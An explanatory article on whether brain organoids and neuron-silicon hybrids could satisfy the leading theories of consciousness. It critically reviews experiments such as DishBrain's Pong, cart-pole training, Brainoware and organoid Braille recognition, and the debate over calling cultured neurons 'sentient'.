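# Could brain organoids and neuron-silicon hybrids satisfy every theory of consciousness?

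## What are brain organoids and neuron-silicon hybrids, and why might they satisfy every theory?

A brain organoid is a small piece of living tissue, usually no more than a few millimetres across, that researchers grow from stem cells in the laboratory. It contains neurons, which arrange themselves into a three-dimensional structure and fire electrical signals. A neuron-silicon hybrid connects such tissue, or a flat layer of neurons, to electronics that stimulate the cells and record their firing. The recorded signals can then be used for a task, such as steering a figure in a video game. Biologists developed organoids to study how the human brain grows and what goes wrong in brain diseases, and engineers have more recently begun to treat them as a kind of computer.

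These systems matter to the debate over artificial consciousness because they seem to avoid two objections to the idea that ordinary AI could be conscious. Some theories hold that a computer program cannot be conscious, however capable it is, because the machine running it is not alive or because its chips have the wrong physical causal structure. A culture of human neurons is alive, and its cells act on one another directly. If electronics could add whatever the tissue lacks, a single system might meet the conditions of all the main theories.

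Those theories contradict one another. A system that satisfied them all would be interesting because it would be a candidate for consciousness whichever theory turned out to be right.

### From a skin cell to an organoid

The process starts with a volunteer's cells, typically from skin or blood. A laboratory reprograms them into induced pluripotent stem cells, immature cells that can develop into any specialised type. Shinya Yamanaka discovered this technique about twenty years ago and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2012. Before then, researchers took human stem cells from embryos, a practice that was tightly regulated and very controversial, according to Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). Reprogramming let almost any laboratory make its own stem cells.

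To grow an organoid, researchers gather the stem cells into a small sphere and set it in a sticky gel that holds it together. In a 2013 study, Madeline Lancaster's team, then in Vienna, let the spheres develop unguided. Other groups feed the cells specific molecules at set times, over weeks or months, to push them towards one region of the nervous system, such as the cortex, the brainstem or the spinal cord. Nobody can grow a whole brain this way, and the methods do not always produce the intended tissue. Annie Kathuria, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, told Undark that she once tried to make a different type of nerve-cell cluster and ended up with brainstem organoids. In 2025 her group published a method for making an assembloid, a structure in which two or more organoids of different brain regions are joined and their neurons connect. The group's assembloid was about the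 size of a small blueberry.

Researchers can make a flat culture from the same stem cells by turning them into neurons and spreading the neurons in a single layer over a surface.

Both kinds of culture are far smaller than a brain. An organoid usually has between tens of thousands and a few million cells, while a human brain has an average of 86 billion neurons, according to the Hindustan Times' *Spark notes*. An organoid of 100,000 cells has one cell for every 860,000 neurons in a brain, and some of those cells are not neurons. A fetal brain is a fairer comparison, but it is also far larger. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues (2023), in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, put the neocortical part of the fetal brain at about 3 billion cells at twelve weeks. Their own organoids were less than half a millimetre wide and had fewer than 100,000 cells, though other groups had grown organoids to between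 3 and 5 millimetres.

Organoids are hard to grow larger because most have no blood vessels. Oxygen and nutrients have to seep in from the surrounding liquid, and cells deeper than about 0.3 millimetres starve. Organoids also have limited lifespans. In *Brain Organoid Computing*, Talavera and Ulmann (2025) give a range from around 100 days to 15 months or more, depending on how a laboratory maintains and uses the tissue.

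### Joining neurons to a chip

The connection runs through an electrode array, a chip with many small electrodes on its surface. The electrodes can pass current into nearby cells and pick up spikes, the brief voltage changes neurons produce when they fire.

To give a hybrid a task, software encodes some fact about the task, such as the position of a ball on a screen, as a pattern of stimulation at chosen electrodes. The neurons respond, and activity spreads through the connections they have formed. The electrode array records the resulting spikes, and a decoder program turns the recording into an action or an answer, usually by rules the experimenters set beforehand about what activity in each region of the array represents. An open-loop experiment ends there, while in a closed-loop experiment the action changes the task environment and the cells receive the result as new stimulation.

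"Hybrid" covers a wide range of devices built on this plan. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (2025) cites work by Küchler and colleagues in which neurons grown along a set path acted as a single logic gate. Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company, has given more ambitious closed-loop demonstrations with the games Pong in 2022 and Doom in 2026. It now sells the CL1, a shoebox-sized unit containing neurons, silicon and a life-support system, for more than $35,000. FinalSpark, a Swiss firm, lets researchers run experiments over the internet on organoids in its laboratory.

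Poor contact between tissue and chip limits what any hybrid can do. An organoid is roughly a ball while most electrode arrays are flat, so little of its surface touches an electrode. A flat culture fits the chip much better but lacks the layering and dense packing of cells that organoids can have. Smirnova and colleagues were developing soft shells that fold electrodes around an organoid, and also considered the needle-like probes used in the brains of mice. By their estimate, one probe in an organoid a millimetre wide could record from 384 sites at a time and would be close enough to detect about 14 per cent of the cells. Stimulation is cruder still, because experimenters mostly do not know how many cells a pulse affects. Talavera and Ulmann conclude that there is not yet a general method for reliably getting information into and out of organoids.

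### The organoid intelligence programme

Smirnova and colleagues coined the term "organoid intelligence" for the plan to turn organoids into computers. They propose to enlarge organoids to about 10 million cells and feed them through fine channels in place of blood vessels. Electrodes would surround the tissue, and researchers would train it with feedback on the results of its activity. Later they would attach sensors, then retinal organoids to provide something like visual input, and eventually link many organoids in networks.

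Their main motive is efficiency. The Frontier supercomputer draws about 21 megawatts, while a human brain, which by their estimate performs a similar number of operations per second, runs on about 20 watts. They offer the comparison only as an illustration, and it is about brains rather than organoids. The equipment that keeps a culture alive also uses energy, which matters a great deal when the organoid is half a millimetre wide.

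In early 2023 this was almost entirely a proposal. The paper identified no relevant work that used organoids as learning systems, and the closest work it cited was the Pong experiment, which used a flat culture. Later that year, Cai and colleagues used an organoid as part of a speech-recognition system, according to the review *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*.

Smirnova and colleagues say they aim to recreate functions related to learning, cognition and computing, not human consciousness. But they want to add several features that theorists of consciousness care about, including sensory input, memory and communication between regions. They expect ethical concern to grow as organoids acquire these features.

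### What each theory demands

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's formula, an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. It probably feels like something to be a bat, but probably not to be a stone. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system that experienced a faint flicker of light without pleasure or discomfort would be conscious but not sentient.

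Writers on organoids often use "sentience" for something much weaker than conscious experience. Smirnova and colleagues use it to mean a response to sensory input. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) points out that the Pong researchers also used the word without implying any experience, and he avoids it because of such confusion. A claim that neurons in a dish are "sentient" may therefore mean only that they react to input.

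The conditions for consciousness that matter to organoids and hybrids fall into four families.

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed recurrent processing theory. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of the brain, which extract shapes, colours and even faces. Lamme holds that this forward sweep is unconscious. In his view, a perception becomes conscious when later areas send signals back to earlier ones and the areas interact, whether or not the person attends to it or could report it.

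Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living things that computation alone does not provide. Seth, one of its main defenders, holds that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He connects consciousness with the way organisms regulate their bodies and regenerate their own material. He allows that an artefact, even one that isn't carbon-based, might be conscious if it were alive in the relevant sense.

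Integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a physical system's irreducible causal power over itself. Its proponents start from features they believe every experience has, such as unity, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. The system's parts must affect one another in a way that any division into separate pieces would disrupt. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures how far this holds. Consciousness belongs to a complex, a set of units with more integrated information than any set that overlaps it. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), where proponents of five theories summarize their views, the IIT entry describes an experience as a cause-effect structure, "not a computation, a function, or a process".

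On functional theories, consciousness depends instead on what a system does with its information. According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. Stanislas Dehaene and other supporters of global neuronal workspace theory hold that information is conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as memory, planning and speech. Dehaene accepts that a machine could in principle have this architecture. That fits computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material.

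| Family | What it demands | Could a program on an ordinary chip meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Feedback from later to earlier stages of sensory processing | Perhaps, if the function of the feedback is what counts |
| Biological naturalism | Life, or processes that only living systems carry out | No |
| Integrated information theory | Physical units that form a complex with irreducible causal power | No: only the chip's own circuits count, not the program |
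| Functional theories (workspace, higher-order) | Broadcast to many processes, or representation of the system's own states | Yes, if computational functionalism is true |

These families overlap. The summary in Mudrik and colleagues also describes recurrent processing theory as a kind of functionalism, with the qualification that in most brains feedback happens to carry out the relevant functions. The theory has its own row because it points to a feature of circuits that a biologist can look for in tissue. The list is also incomplete, so "every theory" means the leading contenders. Mudrik and colleagues acknowledge that the theories they compare rely mainly on the cortex, and that other theorists look to structures beneath it.

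### The argument for hybrids

Seth concludes that artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's present course but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or more life-like. A hybrid moves in both directions at once. The case for taking hybrids seriously runs as follows:

1. Conventional AI fails the biological condition because silicon chips are not alive, and it fails the IIT condition because of the way its hardware is wired.
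2. Living neurons remove both of those objections.
3. Electronics can give the neurons inputs and outputs, and can add functions that the neurons lack.
4. So a hybrid of living neurons and electronics might meet all the conditions.

Each of the three premises is contested.

Some critics reject the biological objection to silicon in premise 1 outright, while others want it stated more precisely. Seth says that his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible without disproving it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If so, some non-living machine could have them. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, argues that because hybrids of evolved and engineered material are possible, nobody is likely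 to find a convincing limit on what consciousness can be made from. The objection from IIT, which matters only to those who accept the theory, is about wiring. Under IIT, whether a chip is conscious depends on its physical circuits rather than on what it computes, and proponents argue that the circuits of ordinary processors fall short.

Premise 2 may understate what the theories require. Seth does not hold that all life is conscious, so on his view living cells could avoid the objection to silicon and still not be the right kind of living system. On IIT, neurons that affect one another might form a complex, but someone has to show that they do and how much Φ it has. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023) attempts something like this for the Pong culture, which was a flat layer of cells, not an organoid. The paper compares the culture with workspace, recurrent, higher-order and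 integrated information theories and finds that only the last allows that it could be conscious. It uses an early version of IIT to infer a Φ above zero from the cells' firing and their response to the game, but does not calculate causal power. Talavera and Ulmann also identify IIT as the only widely acknowledged theory on which organoids could count as conscious, and they report that some researchers think it fundamentally flawed for judging such cultures.

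Premise 3 is partly an engineering forecast. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* says that a workspace requires long-term memory and a system for assigning value. It finds neither in the Pong culture and treats their absence as a limit of present technology. Engineers could already provide both in software, but it is disputed whether these functions would then belong to the neurons. If a computer stores the memories and does the broadcasting, a critic can say that the neurons have become one component of a machine that would work much the same without them.

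The same worry affects the step to the conclusion. On IIT, anything outside the complex contributes nothing directly to the experience. If the complex included the neurons but not the chip, the chip's functions would not belong to whatever was conscious. Each condition would then be met by something in the hybrid, but no one thing in it would meet them all.

### Three different questions

Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who works with organoid researchers, told Undark that present organoids are too small and "don't have the right architecture". He compared them to a broom closet or a stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper.

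Greely's remark does not settle whether a feasible system could meet the conditions. That depends on how far researchers can get with larger organoids, artificial blood supply, assembloids and better electrodes, and on whether these advances would produce what the theories require or simply more tissue.

Meeting a theory's conditions may not be enough for consciousness. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* suggests that the Pong culture could be conscious because it integrates information, but this follows only if IIT is true. Seth calls it "a high bar" for a theory to specify conditions that really are sufficient. In his judgement, all current theories are probably wrong or at best incomplete, and many describe how consciousness might work in creatures already believed to have it, rather than what would produce it anywhere. Agreement among the theories would not show that their conditions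 are sufficient, because most of them rest on evidence from the same few kinds of brain and could share a mistake.

The discussion below answers the questions about present and feasible systems. It leaves open whether meeting the conditions is enough for consciousness, so even a hybrid that met them all would be only a strong candidate.

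## How do cultured neurons learn a task?

The best-known attempt to teach neurons in a dish is DishBrain. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected flat cultures of human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of Pong with one paddle and no opponent. They reported that within minutes the cultures got better at returning the ball.

Closed loops of this kind predate DishBrain. Steve Potter's group used cultured neurons to control a simulated animal in the early 2000s, and another team used them to control the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft, according to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. DishBrain added human cells and a feedback rule that came from a general theory of how brains work.

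### One loop of DishBrain

The researchers plated about 800,000 mouse cells, or about a million human cells, on an electrode array of about eight square millimetres. The game then ran as follows:

1. Software signals the position of the ball by stimulating one of eight electrodes in a "sensory" area. The choice of electrode represents where the ball is relative to the paddle. The pulses come 4 times a second when the ball is at the far wall and speed up to 40 times a second as it reaches the paddle's side.
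2. Nearby neurons respond and activity spreads through the culture. The array records from about a thousand electrodes, and the software counts spikes every 10 milliseconds.
3. The software compares two "motor" regions. More activity in the first moves the paddle up, and more activity in the second moves it down.
4. If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second. The game then carries on.
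5. If the paddle misses, the electrodes deliver stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, a new ball sets off in a random direction.

Nothing in the dish corresponds to a screen or a paddle. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' group, argued on its blog that Pong was essentially a metaphor, because the same inputs and outputs could be drawn as many other things. That is true of the picture, but the neurons were in a real closed loop, in which their activity changed the stimulation they received.

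The decoder was also simple. It rescaled the activity of the two motor regions, because a culture that was more active on one side would otherwise have driven the paddle to one edge. Apart from that, its rules did not change during play and it contained no machine learning, so any improvement over a session had to come from the cells.

### Did the cultures improve?

Each session lasted twenty minutes, and the team compared the first five minutes with the remaining fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the number of hits before a miss. The main comparison covered 399 sessions. Of these, 138 used human cells from 11 cultures and 101 used mouse cells from 9 cultures.

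The other sessions were controls. In 80 of them the array held only nutrient liquid, to check that the equipment could not produce hits by itself. The check was needed because in pilot work the software sometimes counted its own pulses as spikes, and the team had to change how it filtered them out. In 42 sessions a living culture moved the paddle but received no information about the ball. In 38, a computer simulation moved the paddle with random noise.

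Only the living cultures that received information about the ball improved. Kagan and colleagues plot the rally lengths and report t = 6.15 for the change over time in mouse cells and t = 10.44 in human cells, both with p-values far below one in a million. If these tests compared early and late play within the same sessions, the average gain was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the gains for mouse cells and about 0.9 for human cells. These effects are moderate to large by the usual conventions, but they do not mean the cultures became good at Pong.

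The human cultures did worse than the empty arrays and the random noise in the first five minutes, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The comparison with the controls later in the session is more informative. In that period, both human and mouse cultures had longer average rallies than every control group. However, the mouse cultures did not beat the empty arrays on how often the paddle missed the ball without a single hit. Repeated sessions with one culture are not independent, so the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of cultures (20) than on the number of sessions (239).

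A second experiment varied the feedback while still telling the cultures where the ball was.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Did rallies get longer over the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Brief synchronised pulses | Random pulses, then a new ball in a random direction | Yes |
| Silent | No extra signal | No stimulation for the same period, then a new ball in a random direction | No |
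| No feedback | No extra signal | The ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No |

Information about the ball was therefore not enough for learning. Cultures in the silent condition did not improve significantly over time, but late in the session they did better than cultures with no feedback.

The cultures seemed to start learning from scratch in each session, which Kagan and colleagues thought unsurprising because cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory.

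### Predictability or ordinary plasticity?

It isn't obvious why random pulses should teach a culture anything, since a layer of cortical neurons lacks the reward system that lets an animal learn from food or pain. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that researchers had previously suggested rewarding cultures with dopamine. Kagan and colleagues instead took their feedback rule from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper.

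The theory starts from a mathematical definition of surprise. If a system's model of the world gives an input o the probability P(o), the surprise of that input is −log₂ P(o). An input with a probability of one half has 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one sixteenth has 4 bits. A system generally cannot calculate surprise directly. Another quantity, variational free energy, is never lower than the surprise, so reducing it lowers the maximum possible surprise.

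The system can do this by revising its model to predict the input better, or by acting on the world so that the input matches the model. The theory holds that any self-organising system that remains distinct from its environment does both. So if a miss leads to noisy input and a hit leads to orderly input, a culture should change its firing in ways that produce more hits. Returning the ball keeps its input predictable, so on this account the culture doesn't need to want to win.

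The researchers looked for signs of this in the neurons' activity. They divided the array into 18 clusters of electrodes and estimated the probability p that a spike would occur in each 100-millisecond window. They then calculated the entropy of the firing:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the probability of a spike is 50%, and falls to about 0.47 bits when it is 10%. As the theory predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses. The rise remained after the team adjusted for the number of spikes.

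This is weak support for the theory. Entropy measures how irregular the firing is, not how badly a model has predicted its input. A culture that stopped firing altogether would have an entropy of zero. After the same adjustment, the silent feedback raised entropy even more than the random pulses did, yet it produced less learning. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the silent condition still contained some unpredictability because the ball restarted in a random direction. They describe these results as supportive but not conclusive.

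A more familiar explanation is synaptic plasticity, the way connections between neurons strengthen or weaken with use. When a signal from the sensory area activates the correct motor region and the paddle hits the ball, a burst of rapid pulses might strengthen the connections that were just active. After a miss, scattered pulses might disrupt the connections that led to it. Over many rallies, the useful connections would tend to survive. This process requires neither a model of the game nor a tendency to seek predictable input.

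Independent studies covered by *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* show that stimulation can change a culture in this way. Paired pulses at 10 per second both strengthened and weakened connections in cortical cultures, substantially remodelling the network. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the DishBrain results "not a surprise" for this sort of reason, and described them as simple circuit responses.

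Kagan and colleagues also discuss plasticity, and suggest that it might be the mechanism by which a culture reduces free energy. If so, the two accounts are compatible, but the free-energy account may not add anything. Testing whether it does would require an experiment that varies only predictability. But in DishBrain, the pulses after a miss also had twice the voltage of those after a hit, came at a twentieth of the rate and went on for forty times as long. Any of these differences could have affected the synapses.

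Some evidence also suggests that a system can improve at Pong without neurons. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues cite work in which a hydrogel, a water-rich material without cells, appeared to learn when researchers connected it electrically to the game. They treat this as a warning about controls and interpretation. The result means that better play alone is not a sign of anything distinctively neural. It doesn't show that DishBrain's neurons behaved like a gel, however, and the nutrient liquid in DishBrain's own controls did not improve.

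### Training organoids to balance a pole

Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used organoids instead of flat cultures. Their task was cart-pole, a standard engineering problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright, much like balancing a ruler on the palm of the hand. The pole is unstable, so a short lapse in control ends the attempt.

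The team grew cortical organoids from mouse stem cells and first mapped each one's connections. They located neurons by their spontaneous firing, stimulated each one 50 times, and recorded which others responded. They then chose two neurons to receive information about the pole's angle and two to control the cart, preferring pairs with strong direct connections. They set aside another 5 to 12 neurons for training. If an organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in its first cycle, the team chose different input and output neurons. The results therefore come from circuits the researchers picked for being responsive, not from typical tissue.

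An attempt ended when the pole tilted more than 16 degrees. The organoid received no training signal while it was balancing. Between attempts, the software compared the average of the last 5 balancing times with the average of the last 20, and delivered a training signal only if the recent average was lower. There were three versions of training:

- no training signal at all
- rapid pulses to five training neurons chosen at random
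- "adaptive" training, with rapid pulses to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning algorithm, which kept track of which pairs had preceded improvement

The study covered 16 organoids and more than 125 hours of recording. Most training cycles lasted 15 minutes, with 45 minutes of rest between them. To count as proficient, an organoid had to match the top 1 per cent of results from the best random controller the team simulated.

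In the 2024 preprint, 22.8 per cent of cycles with adaptive training (21 of 92) reached that standard, against 4.4 per cent with random training (3 of 68) and 2.3 per cent with none (3 of 131). UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), which describes the later version in *Cell Reports*, gives success rates of 46 per cent for adaptive training and 4.5 per cent for random. Adaptive training did far better in both sets of figures, but its success rate evidently depends on how the researchers select and count their experiments.

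Robbins and colleagues modelled the random training on earlier work that included DishBrain. Random pulses after poor performance helped organoids balance for longer than no pulses (p = 0.031), roughly as the free-energy account would predict, but the effect was small. Choosing the right neurons to stimulate mattered much more. The comparison with DishBrain isn't exact, since the tissue and task were different and success brought no special signal, but the result suggests that unpredictable stimulation alone trains neurons poorly.

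It also complicates the question of what did the learning. The organoid controlled the cart during an attempt, and its responses had changed since the start of the cycle, but the algorithm recorded which stimulation worked. The change in the tissue was also short-lived, and performance returned to its starting level after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, told UC Santa Cruz that lasting improvement would probably need more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several of the brain regions that animals use to learn.

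Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*, conclude that human organoids have the cellular components necessary for basic learning and memory. This makes longer-lasting training plausible, but having these components does not mean an organoid will retain a task.

### Three connected organoids

Yoshiho Ikeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo tested whether the arrangement of the tissue affects what it can learn. The group published the experiment in *Communications Biology*, and Starr (2026) describes it in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*.

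The researchers placed one, two or three human organoids on each chip and left them for more than two weeks. Organoids that shared a chip grew axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, and their activity became synchronised. The team then stimulated two sites on each chip 100 times a day for two weeks. With a single organoid, both sites were on that organoid. With a pair, both sites were on one organoid and the researchers recorded from the other. With three, the two sites were on different organoids and the researchers recorded from the third.

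They wanted to know whether the recorded activity would eventually show which of two sites they had stimulated. They chose sites that at first produced such similar responses that a machine-learning program could identify the source only about half the time, no better than guessing. After two weeks, the responses were still hard to tell apart in the single organoids and the pairs, but in the groups of three they had become easier to distinguish, faster and more stable.

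So repeated input can make organoids that started out alike take on different roles, at least when they are connected in the right way. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes a related experiment with a consistent result. Researchers joined four organoids in a loop and used light to activate them in a fixed order for 12 hours. Afterwards the network's spontaneous activity repeated that order more often than before.

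Both results involve learning in a weaker sense than cart-pole does. Neither network had a task in which a response could be right or wrong, so neither received feedback on whether its response was right. In the Tokyo study, a program outside the tissue told the two signals apart. The third organoid's activity contained information about the source, but the experiment did not require the organoid to use it.

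In the Tokyo experiment, pairs of organoids did no better than single ones, which suggests that adding neurons may not be enough on its own. Performance improved only when separate inputs converged on a third organoid. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from having three organoids or from that particular layout, but it suggests that researchers building larger hybrids will have to consider how they connect organoids as well as how large they grow them.

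### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the DishBrain paper claims that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Seth noted that they were not claiming the cultures had experiences. A Medical Xpress heading, "Sentient, but not conscious", made the same distinction.

Many neuroscientists objected. Two of them wrote a letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which 28 others signed. They objected that the paper used "intelligence" and "sentience" without an established consensus on what those words mean. They also thought the results were too weak to support the conclusions, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon*, which quotes the letter. And they worried that exaggerated claims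 could damage trust in science and set off ethical debates "fueled by misunderstanding".

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary. Work on the free energy principle routinely gives psychological words technical meanings. "Surprise" is the quantity defined above, and a "belief" is a probability distribution. They had used "sentience" in the same way and had defined it in their original paper. They denied overselling the work and pointed out that researchers had already identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They accepted that their introduction had left out earlier studies that Balci and colleagues considered relevant, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

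The defence answers the charge that the paper claimed to have found experience in a dish, but it works less well as a defence of the word "sentience". People decide how to treat something partly by whether it is sentient, so a technical meaning for that word causes more trouble than one for "surprise". The meaning can easily shift, as in an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, about the claim that DishBrain is sentient. The article points out that if sentience means the capacity for pleasure and pain, the culture would have interests that count morally.

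Readers had some reason to connect the technical sense with consciousness. Kagan and colleagues took their definition from a 2020 paper by Friston and others, *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, and wrote in their reply that defining terms this way supports current projects to test theories of consciousness.

The definition is also very broad. A spam filter responds to its input and changes its internal settings as it learns, so it seems to qualify unless "sensory" is read narrowly. The Pong-playing hydrogel might also qualify. If so, calling a culture sentient in this sense gives no reason to think it is conscious.

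### Learning and experience

Whether a system can learn is a poor guide to whether it is conscious. Ordinary software learns tasks much harder than Pong, but few people take this alone as evidence that the software feels anything. A person with severe amnesia may retain almost nothing from one hour to the next and still be conscious throughout. So neither the learning shown by DishBrain and the cart-pole organoids nor their later forgetting is much evidence about whether they have experiences.

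Plasticity could explain how the cultures learned without any stimulation having felt bad to them. Researchers do write that a culture "avoids" unpredictable input, and avoidance in an animal is often a reason to suspect pain, but in these experiments the word describes a change in how often certain firing patterns occur. The cultures also lacked the dopamine system through which rewards shape an animal's behaviour. Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008), in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, listed the absence of attention and behavioural drives as an advantage of studying cultured networks, because it made learning easier to isolate.

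The word "goal-directed" can also mislead, because in DishBrain and cart-pole the researchers chose the goal and decided which signals would follow success or failure. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge this when they call the goal "externally defined". This matters because some theorists treat agency as a condition of consciousness, and a culture that pursued its own goal might count as an agent.

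The experiments show that living neurons can take part in a closed loop and be changed by the results of their own activity. A hybrid that was a serious candidate for consciousness would probably need this ability. But Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved in the cart-pole study, told UC Santa Cruz that the capacity for adaptive computation belongs to cortical tissue itself, since the study's organoids had no body to sustain and no goals to pursue. If he is right, we can't infer from a piece of tissue's ability to learn that it has a body to sustain or goals to pursue, which some theories of consciousness require.

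## How much of a hybrid's work do the living cells do?

DishBrain's decoder followed the same rules throughout a game, so any improvement had to come from the neurons. In many other hybrids, the software learns too, so a score for the whole system does not show how much the neurons contributed. If the software does the task, success is not evidence about the tissue. For example, a video of neurons playing Doom would not show that the neurons can tell an enemy from a wall.

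The same caution applies to memory, decision-making and the other functions that some theories link to consciousness. Anyone who claims that a culture has one of these functions needs evidence that the cells perform it.

### Where learning can take place

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe a hybrid as three functions applied in order:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is a fact about the task and y is an action. The encoder, e, is the software that turns x into stimulation, b is the tissue's response, and d is the decoder.

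Learning can take place at any of these steps:

- The encoder can learn which stimulation leads to good results. A powerful encoder could work out the right action by itself and use the tissue only to pass it on.
- The tissue can change through synaptic plasticity.
- The decoder can learn which action should follow each pattern of spikes. It could also learn a fixed habit, such as always turning left, that scores fairly well whatever the neurons do.

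Researchers can also improve a system from outside, by trying many settings and keeping the best ones.

Tissue can be useful to a hybrid without learning anything, as a lens is to a camera. Whether the tissue learns and whether it contributes are therefore separate questions, and both are worth asking.

### Brainoware and reservoir computing

In reservoir computing, a complex system called the reservoir contributes without having to learn. Engineers feed it inputs and train only a simple component that reads its responses.

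For example, suppose the reader must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A reader that adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a cut-off cannot do this, because if each input alone passes the cut-off, both together will too. But suppose one neuron in the reservoir fires only when both inputs arrive. The reader can then add the two inputs and subtract twice that neuron's activity, which gives 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. The neuron needs no training, but its response must not be a simple sum of its inputs.

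A reservoir can also provide a short memory. Its activity takes time to die away, so its present state depends partly on recent inputs. This is useful for speech, where a sound has to be interpreted along with the sounds before it.

Brainoware, which Cai and colleagues described in *Nature Electronics* in December 2023, used a brain organoid as the reservoir. One task was to identify recordings of Japanese vowels, and the researchers converted features of the sound into the location and strength of electrical pulses. The other was to process a chaotic series, a sequence of numbers from an equation in which tiny differences soon become large. The researchers sent these numbers as pulses of varying strength at fixed intervals. According to *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, the organoids steadily improved at both tasks.

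That improvement may have occurred because the reader learned to decode the organoid's responses better, or because repeated stimulation changed the organoid in a way that made its responses easier to decode. A drug that blocks plasticity can help separate these causes. If accuracy stops rising under the drug while the reader is trained as before, the earlier rise depended on changes in the tissue.

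Reservoir computing requires little of the tissue, only varied responses and a short memory, which many non-living systems also have. An organoid can be a good reservoir without recognising vowels in any sense, because the readout classifies its responses.

### Can organoids read Braille?

The October 2026 version of the Braille study, by Tianyi Liu and two colleagues at the University of Bristol, includes a comparison that most work on hybrids lacks. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 letters ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and matched each to one of an organoid's eight electrodes. The strength and timing of the touch in a region set the number, size, length and delay of the pulses from its electrode.

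The organoids were about half a millimetre wide. The researchers counted the spikes at each of eight electrodes for half a second and gave the totals to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort data into categories. Guessing would give the right letter about 4 per cent of the time. The program was right 61 per cent of the time on average with one organoid, and 83 per cent with the combined responses of three.

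The team then gave the program the stimulation pattern itself, without an organoid, and it scored 82 per cent. An earlier preprint reported the same figures for the organoids but did not include this test, which made their 83 per cent look like an achievement of the tissue. The test shows that most of that performance came from the sensor, the encoder and the classifier.

A single organoid made the letters harder to identify. It reduced the 32 numbers describing the stimulation to eight spike counts, which lost some information. Three organoids gave the program 24 counts, which recovered about as much accuracy as a single organoid had lost. An organoid cannot add information about a letter beyond what the stimulation contained. It could in principle make that information easier to use, as in the example above, but a difference of one percentage point is weak evidence that it did.

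Liu and her colleagues argue that the organoids did make a difference when they added noise to the data:

| Data given to the classifier | No noise | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Missing values | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of three organoids | 83% | 83% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Stimulation pattern, no organoid | 82% | 55% | 67% | 59% | 65% |

They conclude that the tissue is "not a redundant intermediate step". But they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the organoids never received noisy input. The three organoids also provided three responses to each letter, while the direct test used only one copy of the stimulation pattern. Several copies usually protect against errors, whatever produced the copies. A fairer comparison would give the program three separately corrupted copies of the pattern, or add the noise before stimulation.

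A few of the recorded spikes could also have been the experimenters' own stimulation pulses. A pulse can look like a spike, so the researchers ignored the first 10 milliseconds of each recording. But each letter used trains of four to ten pulses spaced 10 milliseconds apart, so most of the pulses came after the ignored period and could have been counted unless the equipment removed them in some other way. The tissue did respond, since activity lasted for up to 60 milliseconds after a single pulse, but a run without any tissue would show how much the pulses added.

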